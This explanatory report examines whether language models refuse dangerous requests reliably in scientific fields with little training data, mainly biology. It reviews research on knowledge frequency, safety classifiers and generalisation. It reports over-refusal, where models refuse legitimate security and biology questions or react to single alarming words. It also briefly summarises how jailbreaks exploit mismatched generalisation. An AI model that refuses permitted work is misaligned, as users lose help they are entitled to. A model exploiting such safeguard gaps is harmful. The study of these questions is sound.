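# AI safety training in scientific fields with little training data and dual-use risk

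## What does it mean for a scientific field to be sparse in a model's training?

Large language models, the computer programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text. People ask them about almost any subject, including sciences in which a good answer could help someone do serious harm. Developers therefore train the models to decline certain requests, and many add separate filters that block others. But the examples used to teach a model to decline cover a much narrower range of topics than the text from which it learned science. Researchers have only recently begun to test, field by field, whether models refuse reliably in specialised fields, especially in parts of biology.

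### How a model learns, and how it learns to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, describes data collection as the first stage of building a model. Developers gather an immense amount of material from the internet, remove duplicates and some harmful content, and sometimes take out passages that contain dangerous knowledge.

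Pretraining comes next and is the largest stage. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, and with text it has to predict what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts connect. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody labels which facts are important, and the model learns chemistry or virology only where it helps to predict text.

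A pretrained model can continue a passage but has no settled habit of helping people or refusing them. Developers instil such habits afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model examples of the behaviour they want, such as a dangerous request followed by a polite refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a scoring system rewards some and penalises others. The scores can come from people's ratings or from written rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its models explains that the company, which makes Claude, aims to align its models with a written "constitution" of values through this later training. Safety training is the part of later training that teaches a model to decline or limit help with harmful requests.

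For years, safety training mostly taught models to decide whether to answer or refuse based on the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a weakness of this approach. In biology, the same innocent question can be safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer in full detail, and a rule based only on the question can't distinguish between the two answers. The paper's alternative, safe-completion training, scores the answer instead and rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within a safety policy.

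This makes refusals harder to count, since a model may now give a general reply to a specific and dangerous question. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test of refusals in biology, counts a reply as an answer if it contains the substance of what the user wanted, however many warnings surround it. A reply that offers only generic or related information counts as a refusal.

A safety classifier works differently because it sits outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect requests in a protected area and harmful output. Anthropic's staff write rules for what is in scope, use them to develop training data, train the classifier on that data, and then look for harmless requests it stops and harmful ones it misses. When this classifier is triggered, the system sends the request to a less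 capable model.

A user may have trouble telling which mechanism is at work. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page of instructions for software developers, when a classifier declines a request, the response includes a label for the policy area. One label covers biology, and the page warns that beneficial life-science work can trigger it too. Someone using a chat window may learn only that no answer came. Marshall and colleagues count both mechanisms as refusals, which reflects what users experience but doesn't show how much of the caution comes from the model itself. The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters.

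### Dual-use knowledge, and why biology is the main case

Knowledge is dual-use when it has legitimate uses but could also be used to cause serious harm. Anthropic gives the mild example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Similarly, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. In such cases, the work and questions of people with good and bad intentions can look alike for much of the process.

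Physics and computing also have dual-use problems, but biology dominates the research because its possible harm is so large and its ordinary benefits are so common. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. By September 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. Yet most people who ask about biology want ordinary help. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, mentions a school pupil who wants gene editing explained and a graduate student whose laboratory reaction keeps failing. SecureBio's researchers estimate that the dangerous part is a tiny fraction of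 a literature of tens of millions of articles.

When hazardous questions are rare, even a good filter can stop more harmless questions than hazardous ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one biology question in a thousand is hazardous, and that a classifier catches 99% of the hazardous questions but also stops 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 questions, it would stop 99 hazardous ones and 999 harmless ones, so about ten people with legitimate questions would be denied an answer for every hazardous question stopped.

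### Four ways for a field to be sparse

When people call a field "data-sparse" they may mean any of four shortages, and a field can suffer from one without the others.

A field can be sparse in a model's training because little public text about it exists. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of what models learn about rare subjects, includes in this category the practical know-how of a trade or profession, such as diagnostic routines and technical practices that few people document. A small research field with a few hundred papers is sparse in this sense, and so are the unwritten lab skills of a large one.

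A field can also be sparse because someone withheld or removed text about it. Authors and governments keep some hazardous findings unpublished, and developers can delete others from the training data before pretraining. Marshall and colleagues recommend deleting material in their highest-risk category. A model with a deliberate gap may fail a question just as it would if nobody had written on the subject, but the gap serves as a safeguard. Ideally, developers keep harmless material on neighbouring topics in the training data.

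A field can be sparse in the sense that a model's training includes few safety examples from it. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on training models to refuse selectively, expresses this shortage as a set difference. Let H be the set of harmful prompts that the developer wants the model to refuse, and let f be the process that generates and labels the training data. The prompts for which f yields an acceptable refusal form the set f⁻¹(Ref). The remaining prompts, D = H \ f⁻¹(Ref), are dropped, so the model is never trained on a refusal for them. One of the paper's remedies pairs each dropped prompt with a neutral refusal from elsewhere. This restores the number of examples, but a topic-neutral refusal doesn't explain why the particular request is dangerous.

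The formula also misses hazards in fields that no one on the team knows, because H contains only the prompts that somebody thought to write. Harmless examples can be scarce too, and *Safety for Whom?* warns that without enough of them a model may learn to refuse the whole topic.

A field can be sparse in the sense that it has few safety tests. This doesn't change the model, but its developer knows less about how it behaves in that field. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of 3,000 questions on scientific misuse, covers twelve disciplines, including law, economics, psychology and sociology. The five earlier benchmarks in its comparison cover between three and seven. Law and economics have plenty of public text, so they were sparse only in the sense that hardly anyone had tested how models handle dangerous requests in them.

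A field can have far more text than safety-training examples. The biomedical literature runs to tens of millions of articles, while Marshall and colleagues report that Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset from NVIDIA, holds 34,248 samples of exchanges between people and models, spread over twelve categories of hazard. Even if every sample concerned biology, there would be hundreds of articles for each one. The comparison is crude, since a single good example may teach a model something that carries over to many topics, and the leading developers have private datasets of unknown size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how little outsiders know about how the most advanced models are made and safeguarded. So when researchers suggest that a field has few safety-training examples, they are nearly always inferring this from how models behave, because no leading developer's count by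 field is available to check.

### Knowing, noticing and declining

A model's reply to a hazardous question depends on its knowledge, its hazard awareness and its willingness to help, which are easy to confuse. Knowledge is whether the weights hold enough information for a correct and useful answer, and hazard awareness is whether the model identifies the request or procedure as dangerous. The table shows the most important combinations.

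| Knowledge | Hazard awareness | Reply | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Declines | The safeguard works as its makers intended |
| Yes | Yes | Answers | A useful answer, perhaps with a warning attached |
| Yes | No | Answers | A useful answer and no sign that anything is wrong |
| No | Yes | Declines | A correct refusal that withholds little |
| No | No | Answers | A vague or invented answer, of little use to anyone |
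| Yes or no | No | Declines | A reaction to the topic or its vocabulary; over-refusal if the request was legitimate |

The difference between what a model has learned and which requests it will answer is clearest in products. Anthropic released the model described in its September 2026 system card under two names. Both versions have the same weights, and so the same knowledge, but the one for the general public has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The other relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users.

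They come apart inside the model too. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a study of ways to handle dual-use knowledge, compares several training methods, and its authors point out that ordinary refusal training leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights and changes only the behaviour. This creates a trap for anyone who measures safety by accuracy. If a model scores badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, it may be ignorant or it may be declining, and the score alone cannot separate the two. The study therefore adds a measure called refusal selectivity:

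selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions ÷ refusal rate on hazardous questions)

A model that refuses 80% of hazardous questions and 20% of harmless ones has a selectivity of 0.75. It would score 0 if it refused both at the same rate and 1 if it refused only the hazardous ones.

Testing whether a model notices hazards requires a different kind of test, because a direct request makes the danger obvious. Marshall and colleagues describe another group's test, which hides a hazard in ordinary-looking research tasks and checks whether the model mentions it.

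### The hypothesis and two rivals

The hypothesis is that as training data on a field becomes scarcer, a model's refusals of dangerous requests decline faster than its knowledge. Pretraining includes obscure papers along with famous ones, but people choose or design the examples for safety training, and they are likely to think of familiar dangers first. Badhe and colleagues report something similar in reinforcement learning from human ratings, where the scoring model learns from a small dataset that leans heavily towards common subjects.

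The relative speed matters because the share of hazardous questions that get a correct answer depends on both capability and refusal. Suppose a model could correctly answer a share k of a field's hazardous questions and refuses a share r. If refusals are unrelated to whether the model could answer correctly, it gives correct answers to k × (1 − r) of the questions. Using invented figures again, that is 4.5% in a well-covered field with k = 0.9 and r = 0.95. In a sparse field where k has slipped to 0.6 and r has fallen to 0.5, it is 30%, even though the model could answer fewer of the questions correctly.

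If knowledge declines just as fast, as the rival view holds, the danger mostly disappears. With k at 0.08 in the sparse field, a model that had lost half its refusals would still answer only 4% of the questions correctly. Models certainly do worse on rare subjects. Badhe and colleagues cite a medical study in which open-source models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases, although the prompts contained the relevant signs. But the models still identified about 40%, and a developer would hardly accept that rate of correct answers to hazardous questions. The survey's evidence on languages with little training text is also mixed. Models working in those languages are more likely to produce unsafe content, which fits the hypothesis, but they are also worse at following instructions and keeping to the task, which fits the rival view.

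Others would expect the opposite failure, in which models and filters become too cautious in unfamiliar fields. Badhe and colleagues also find support for this in studies where heavily tuned models refused obscure but harmless questions. The evidence from filters is stronger. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, and in August reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in its own testing. But Anthropic chose that caution deliberately because of the stakes, so it is little evidence of how a model behaves in an unfamiliar field.

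Recent measurements show over-caution, but mostly in a few models and on prompts near dangerous topics. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one model answered only about 37% of a set of harmless and near-boundary biology prompts in October and about 57% in early November. In SecureBio's earlier comparison of 52 models, nearly all answered nearly every prompt in that set, and the wrongly refused prompts were mostly close to dangerous topics.

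Both failures could also occur in one product. A developer who suspects that a model's refusals are patchy in some field has good reason to put a broad filter in front of it. An outside tester would then record too much caution, even though the model behind the filter had too little, and only a test with the filter switched off would reveal this.

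## How does a model's knowledge depend on how often a fact appears in its training text?

A lack of training text makes a field safer only if it keeps models from learning that field. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023), which first appeared in November 2022, is the founding study of this question. It counted the training documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions and compared that count with how often models answered correctly.

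### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal and colleagues used entity linking to count relevant documents. Entity linking software matches each mention of a person, place or thing to an entry in a reference database, so different names for the same person count as one. The researchers ran it over 2.1 terabytes of text from collections that developers use for pretraining, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They then linked the names in two standard question sets. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence.

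A document can mention both Dante and his birthplace without saying that he was born there. The researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some useful information. Counting documents that mention both names therefore gives only a rough measure of how often a fact appears. Requiring both names still mattered, because a model can be trained on many documents about a subject and miss a particular fact about it. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the subject alone no longer predicted whether a model would answer correctly.

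The main results come from BLOOM, a family of open-weight models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters. The largest model answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents in its training text, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. If that rate is constant across the range, the model would correctly answer about 35% of questions with 100 relevant documents and about 45% of those with 1,000. The first 10-point gain would require 90 more documents, and the last would require 9,000 more. At the same rate, a training collection five times as large, with the same mix of topics, would add only about seven points.

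A more varied collection might not help much either. When the trivia questions are ranked by number of relevant documents, their order is nearly the same in all five collections in the study, with rank correlations of 0.87 or higher, so a topic that is rare in one is usually rare in the others.

Rare questions don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text. They then sampled 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. On questions that had few to begin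 with, both models did badly, so the deletion made little difference. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but that wouldn't explain why its accuracy fell most on the questions that had lost the most documents.

Larger models did better on rare facts, but the gains were small relative to the increase in size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as its largest version has. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 10¹⁵, which would still be thousands of times larger. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because the trend comes from models spanning only a 300-fold range of sizes, and extending it means assuming that nothing but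 size changes.

Retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant text and adds it to the model's prompt, worked much better. When the researchers supplied the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, accuracy rose most on rare facts, and models did better on them than on common ones, reversing the usual trend. When an ordinary keyword search supplied three passages instead, models still beat their unaided scores at every level of frequency, though the search itself worked slightly less well for rare facts.

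### Why models learn rare facts badly

Badhe and colleagues explain that the expected change a fact makes to a model's weights during pretraining is proportional to how often the fact appears. A common fact repeatedly moves the weights in the same direction, while a rare fact moves them only occasionally, and later text can undo the change. A model can also lower its average error by predicting whatever is typical. In the survey's example, it may learn to predict that a person born in 18th-century France was a peasant, which is usually a good guess but doesn't help it recall facts about a particular person.

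*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model will give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern. This minimum error rate may not apply to a scientific field as a whole, because much of science does follow patterns. For example, a chemist can often guess how an unfamiliar compound behaves from related compounds.

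Models can also store only a limited amount of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the limit by training models on facts about invented people, such as their birth dates, universities and employers, which let them control exactly what the models read. Models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only about 1 bit after 100 exposures. The invented birth dates had 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, so one date holds log₂(67,200) ≈ 16 bits. Storing it would take about eight parameters after 1,000 exposures and sixteen after 100.

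Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters, storing 2 bits per parameter, could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But other text competes for that space. When they mixed in seven parts of useless text for every part of useful text, the model's capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold if each fact appeared 100 times in training, but only 1.3-fold if each appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. They compare the marker to a website's name at the top of its pages. A journal's name might similarly help a model retain facts from a small scientific literature.

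Competition for capacity can also leave a model with almost no knowledge of a subject. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies mixed with ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the mix or less, but about 80% of them when they made up 40%. A smaller model, trained with a 20% share, learned almost nothing from the biographies even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. This happens because a model with limited capacity does best to use it where it most reduces prediction errors, which excludes a minor subject until the model is large enough or the subject's share is big enough.

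Those percentages don't apply to commercial models, because the threshold falls as models grow. But Gu and colleagues' caution that a small model's performance on a small subject may predict little about a larger model's does apply. A developer who finds that a small model performs poorly on a hazardous field has therefore learned little about the next, larger one.

Finally, facts interfere with one another. A model represents more features than its internal space has dimensions, so the representations overlap. According to the theoretical work that Badhe and colleagues cite, the overlap degrades rare features most.

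### Do current models still show the pattern?

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, built a formula on this idea of interference, in which frequency strengthens the signal of a fact and a larger model has less background noise. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked automatically whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. For 16 models of known size, the quality of the references fitted

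quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Size and topic together explain about 60% of the variation.

The ratio of the two coefficients, 1.48 ÷ 0.46, is about 3.2, so a tenfold larger model offsets a drop of more than a thousandfold in the number of works. Even so, the largest model of known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout. By the formula, closing that gap would take a model with about 50 trillion parameters. But these two topics are an extreme pair, and across all 24 topics the model's scores had almost no correlation with the number of works, because most were already high. Naming ten real papers from a literature of 32 is also a demanding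 test, and someone could know the main findings of such a field and still fail it.

When a model's training data is public, researchers can count directly how often a fact appears in it. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with frequency in all the models with public training data that it covers. *LMEnt* (2025) finds the same, but adds that frequency alone doesn't determine which facts a model learns and forgets. When a fact first appears in training may also matter.

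For closed models, researchers have to use a stand-in for how often a fact appears in the training text. *Beyond Questions* (2026) uses the number of statements about a subject in Wikidata, a public database of facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recalled about 24% of the facts on the least prominent subjects and 39% on the most prominent. The share of its statements that were correct rose only from 76% to 79%. So on obscure subjects the model mostly gave less information, but what it gave was about as reliable as on prominent ones.

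Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models with questions at seven levels of obscurity. On the sixth level, GPT-5 scored 44% and the later GPT-5.5 scored 67%. On the seventh, the best models scored about 22–28%, partly through lucky guesses. Li set the levels mainly by which reference models could answer a question, so the levels don't independently measure how often a fact appears in training text. Among open-weight models of the same size, newer ones scored no higher than older ones, which suggests that knowledge of obscure facts has grown mainly because models have become larger. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Claude Opus 4.6, probably because it answered "I don't know" more often. Li treats the scores of such models as lower bounds on their knowledge.

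*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) poses a more basic challenge to the idea that models don't know rare facts. The researchers tested separately whether a model had stored a fact and whether it could recall it. To test storage, they gave the model the passage that leads up to the fact in Wikipedia and had it supply the fact. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there).

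The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. The difference in recall was much larger. The model could recall 85% of the popular facts it had stored and 63% of the rare ones. Reasoning before answering reduced this gap from 21 points to 12.5. Models designed to reason could use reasoning to recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

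This seems to contradict the other studies, but they tested different kinds of rare facts. Even a seldom-visited Wikipedia page belongs to an encyclopedia that developers are likely to favour in training. Li's hardest questions include ones about computer scientists whose work has only 10 to 50 citations, and reasoning brought no gain at that level. The leading models seem to have learned nearly all of Wikipedia but to lack some of the more obscure facts outside it. In a scientific field with a few hundred papers, they have probably learned the main findings but not the details. Models can also fail a plain question about a fact they have learned, so a wrong answer doesn't show that they lack it.

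### Genes and rare diseases

Studies in biology find the same pattern, although the cause is harder to identify. *SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long et al., 2026) tested 27 models on human genes. The models were consistently more accurate on genes with standard names than on genes with provisional names, which typically have few publications. Some of this difference may come from the names themselves, because a standard name often contains a clue to what the gene does, while a provisional name is little more than a serial number.

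Language models can be asked to rank the genes that might explain a patient's illness. *Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they tend to rank a gene higher if it has more entries in ClinVar, a public database on genetic variants and health. This looks like a bias toward well-studied genes.

More biomedical training didn't reliably help. BioMistral, which had extra training on biomedical papers, scored 33.6 overall in Huang and colleagues' test, while the general-purpose Mistral model of the same size scored 34.0. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because papers and clinical notes seldom spell out the basic gene attributes that the questions ask about. This fits what Kandpal and colleagues found with trivia, where text about a subject didn't make up for a lack of text connecting it to the answer.

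Diagnostic accuracy falls steeply for the rarest diseases in small models and less steeply in a large one. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, found that eight small open-weight models put the right diagnosis first in about 40% of cases of less rare diseases, but in at most 4.6% of cases of diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 18.6% of cases in the rarest group, and in 22.4% with reasoning. However, a disease that few patients have can still appear often in journals. When Jiang and colleagues compared diseases with similar amounts of text, the gap barely changed, but they had too few pairs to determine whether the amount of text or something else caused it.

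### Why capability scores don't measure frequency

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) gives the most recent scores for hazardous biology. OpenAI's model scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. It scored about three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on that test, but lower on a test of molecular biology and on World-Class Biology, which covers highly specialised knowledge.

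The lower scores are relative to an earlier model on the same questions. They don't compare common facts with rare ones, so they can't show that the model knows less about more specialised biology. Measuring the effect of frequency would require counting the relevant documents for each question, and OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. The tests also differ in more than how rare their facts are. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes them as covering distinct kinds of capability that matter for misuse. A question can also be hard because it takes several steps of reasoning from well-known facts.

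Refusals also complicate the comparison. SecureBio excludes refused questions from these scores to avoid counting refusal as ignorance, but this means two models may be scored on different sets of questions. In an earlier SecureBio assessment, two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of the tests and outscored the model under assessment on the questions they answered. If the refused questions were harder than average, those scores overstated how much the two models knew.

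The virology score does show that a model's knowledge can cover a specialised field well. SecureBio draws its questions from research and laboratory work. They test practical know-how that is supposed to be scarce in text, yet the model scored almost three times as high as the expert baseline.

### Can developers assume that a model doesn't know a thinly covered field?

The assumption is often reasonable for a small model without search tools, but it is much weaker for a leading model. The rival view in the previous section, that ignorance removes most of the danger, required the share of hazardous questions a model could answer correctly to fall from 0.9 to 0.08. In Smith and colleagues' results, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score for listing references fell from 0.90 to 0.43 when the literature was about 37,500 times smaller. Listing references is a different task from answering hazardous questions,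 so the comparison is loose. But if knowledge falls by only half across such a large difference in coverage, refusals wouldn't have to weaken very much for the number of useful answers to rise.

Search tools weaken the assumption further. If a model can find a text by searching, it no longer matters much how often the text appeared in training, or whether a developer removed it on purpose. But search doesn't make a model an expert. When Huang and colleagues gave models research abstracts about a gene and asked for its functions in a standard vocabulary, the models tended to list fewer correct terms and more unsupported ones. The trivia questions of Kandpal and colleagues were easier in this respect, because the model only had to pick the answer out of the passage.

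Reasoning helps a model recall facts it has stored, and it may let the model work out an unfamiliar case from general principles. But it does little to supply an arbitrary detail that the model never stored.

The assumption is safest for details that nobody has published and that no general principle would predict, such as an unrecorded laboratory habit that a procedure depends on. It is much less safe for a field with a few hundred accessible papers. A developer can't tell these situations apart from a low score on questions answered from memory, because missing knowledge, poor recall or caution could each produce the same score. A better test would allow search and reasoning and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

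## Why might refusals generalise less well than knowledge?

Leading models know a fair amount about fields with little training data, so safety there depends on whether they also decline dangerous requests. They may not, because safety training covers a narrower range of topics than pretraining. A model can extend what it learned from a few examples to many new cases, but it is less clear whether it can do so when the danger is obscure.

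### Abilities that safety training never covered

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) named the problem mismatched generalisation. Pretraining gives a model abilities that safety training does not cover, so when a request draws on one of them, the model may follow the instruction competently but without the caution it shows on familiar topics. The paper distinguishes this from competing objectives, where a model has learned to refuse a kind of request but its training to follow instructions conflicts with the refusal.

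The paper's models date from early 2023, so its measurements are now mostly of historical interest, but its point about model size still matters. Wei and colleagues warned that larger models might make the mismatch worse unless developers extended safety training to broader domains. A larger model learns more from the same small scientific literature, while the set of safety examples grows only if somebody adds to it. Wei and colleagues therefore called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

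Safety training may not need an example of every danger. A model that has learned to refuse help with burglary will probably refuse help with car theft too. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) found this kind of transfer in a model with 8 billion parameters. They divided harmful prompts into "global" harms, which people recognise everywhere, and "local" harms, which depend on a particular culture or history. Training on local examples alone cut harmful answers to global prompts by about 78%, more than training on global examples did.

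So learning to refuse one kind of harm can carry over to another. But native speakers wrote these prompts about topics such as self-harm and prejudice, and could recognise the harm without scientific training. The result doesn't show whether refusals carry over to requests whose danger only a specialist would notice.

### Recognising a hazard takes expertise

Identifying a harmful request often requires expertise. Anyone can see that a request for help with a robbery is wrong, but it may take years of training to know whether changing one step of a laboratory procedure makes the result safer or more dangerous. Millière (2025) makes this point in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, as part of a philosophical argument against erasing hazardous knowledge from models. A model without knowledge of the field may be worse at recognising what it should refuse.

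Millière also argues that current training teaches models to respond safely to prompts like those in the training set, but does not give them a general ability to weigh helpfulness against harm. His evidence comes from deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards, so it bears only indirectly on ordinary questions in unfamiliar fields.

Gan, Li and Luo (2026) formalise the point about expertise in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, which studies models that developers have trained further in a speciality such as programming or medicine. They treat whether such a model answers correctly and whether it judges safety correctly as functions of E, everything the model knows about its field. They call this capability–safety coupling. A general-purpose model that lacks E can't reliably tell a dangerous answer from a mistaken refusal, so it is poorly suited to supervising the specialised model.

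Gan and colleagues argue for the coupling but don't measure it. Their programming model wrote insecure code in 18% of cases, their mathematics model gave safe responses to 92% of sensitive prompts, and their medical model refused 99% of unsafe medical questions. Each figure comes from a different kind of test, so they can't show how safety varies with expertise. Their method uses the specialised model to detect danger, which makes sense if the coupling holds, but they don't compare this with using the general-purpose model.

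The coupling is also a problem for the hypothesis that refusals decline faster than knowledge. If the same expertise supports both, a model that can answer a dangerous question should also recognise the danger, so refusals and knowledge should decline together. The hypothesis can hold only if some models have the expertise to answer a question but don't recognise the hazard, or recognise it but don't act on it.

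The papers in a small field may describe a technique in detail but hardly ever discuss its misuse, so a model could learn the technique without learning its dangers, much as models in the trivia studies missed particular facts about well-covered subjects. A model may also have learned about the danger but not recall it, because a question about a procedure prompts it to recall the procedure and perhaps nothing else. BioSecBench-Refusal, a biology benchmark, tests for this kind of failure. Finally, a model may recognise the danger and answer anyway, because safety training never taught it to refuse when it recognises that kind of danger.

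A small formula separates these possibilities. Let a be the share of hazardous requests that a model recognises as hazardous, b the share of those that it declines, and c the share of unrecognised ones that it declines for some other reason, such as an alarming word. Then

refusal rate = a × b + (1 − a) × c

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model recognises 95% of hazardous requests in a familiar field, and that it refuses 95% of those it recognises and 10% of those it doesn't. It then refuses about 91% of hazardous requests overall. If it recognises only 40% of them in an unfamiliar field, and the other rates stay the same, the overall refusal rate falls to 44%. The rate would also fall to 44% if the model still recognised 95% but refused only 46% of those. A tester who sees only the refusal rate can't tell whether the model needs to learn which requests are dangerous or to act on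 the dangers it already recognises.

The filters around the model also need expertise. A safety classifier is usually smaller than the model it monitors, so it may miss the same hazards or more. Blocking an entire topic avoids some of these misses, because it is easier to recognise that a question concerns a certain branch of biology than to judge whether it is dangerous. However, this also leads to over-refusal.

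### Refusals partly follow wording

The quantity c matters because models sometimes refuse for reasons that have little to do with danger. The clearest evidence is false refusals, where the request is harmless, so something else about it must have prompted the refusal.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive or very general replies as refusals. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained security-sensitive terms and 11.2% of the rest. When students mentioned that they had authorisation, the models refused 21.8% of requests, compared with 11.6% when they didn't.

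The students chose their own tasks as well as their own words, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary. Models refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software and none of those about reading system logs, and the first kind naturally contains more alarming terms. Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which requests the models had refused. A predictor that used only sensitive terms and mentions of authorisation scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827.

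The reported rates imply that requests containing sensitive terms account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals, partly because only about 5% of all requests contained such terms. Most of the false refusals must therefore have another cause, and similarity in meaning to harmful requests explains them better than a list of suspect words does.

A single unrelated word can still make a model refuse a harmless request. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added one unrelated word to the end of each of 20 harmless prompts that a small open-weight model almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher with the ten words that ranked highest on their measure of a word's effect than with neutral words. In nearly all of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. The top-ranked words were sexual terms, slurs and words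 for violent crime, so an ordinary technical term would probably have a much smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues tested only English prompts and open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters, and they don't show that safety training caused the sensitivity.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) show that training can cause a model to refuse in response to particular words. They trained several copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on the same 256 harmful requests, with answers that explained the danger. For each copy, they picked one common word, such as "money" or "shoot", and added a stock refusal to the answer only when the request contained that word, about 51 times per word. They tested each copy on 50 harmless requests for each of the five words.

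Each of the five copies answered 6 to 24 percentage points fewer of the harmless requests containing its own word than a copy trained only on explanations. The 24-point drop overstates the effect of the special training on that word, because the other four copies didn't have that training and still answered 18 points fewer of the same requests. Some of the remaining differences amount to only two or three requests. But after only about fifty examples, each copy did worse on its own word than any of the other copies did.

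The form of the training answers also mattered. On one set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, a model trained on stock refusals followed by explanations answered 39%. A model trained on explanations alone answered 71%, and one whose explanations named the particular action and its risk answered 80%. None answered more than 6% of either set of harmful requests. Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals encourage a model to rely on superficial cues. If so, a developer who fills a gap in an unfamiliar field with topic-neutral refusals may teach the model the field's vocabulary but not what is dangerous there.

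These results concern harmless requests, so they don't establish how models treat dangerous ones in specialised fields. A model that relies on familiar wording would plausibly be less cautious where hazards have unfamiliar technical names, but that is an inference. Such a model could also be too cautious when a routine biology question contains a notorious word.

### What languages with little training text can show

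Languages allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can translate a request without changing its meaning and check whether a model refuses it less often. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, reports that safety training in English doesn't transfer reliably to low-resource languages, which have little training text.

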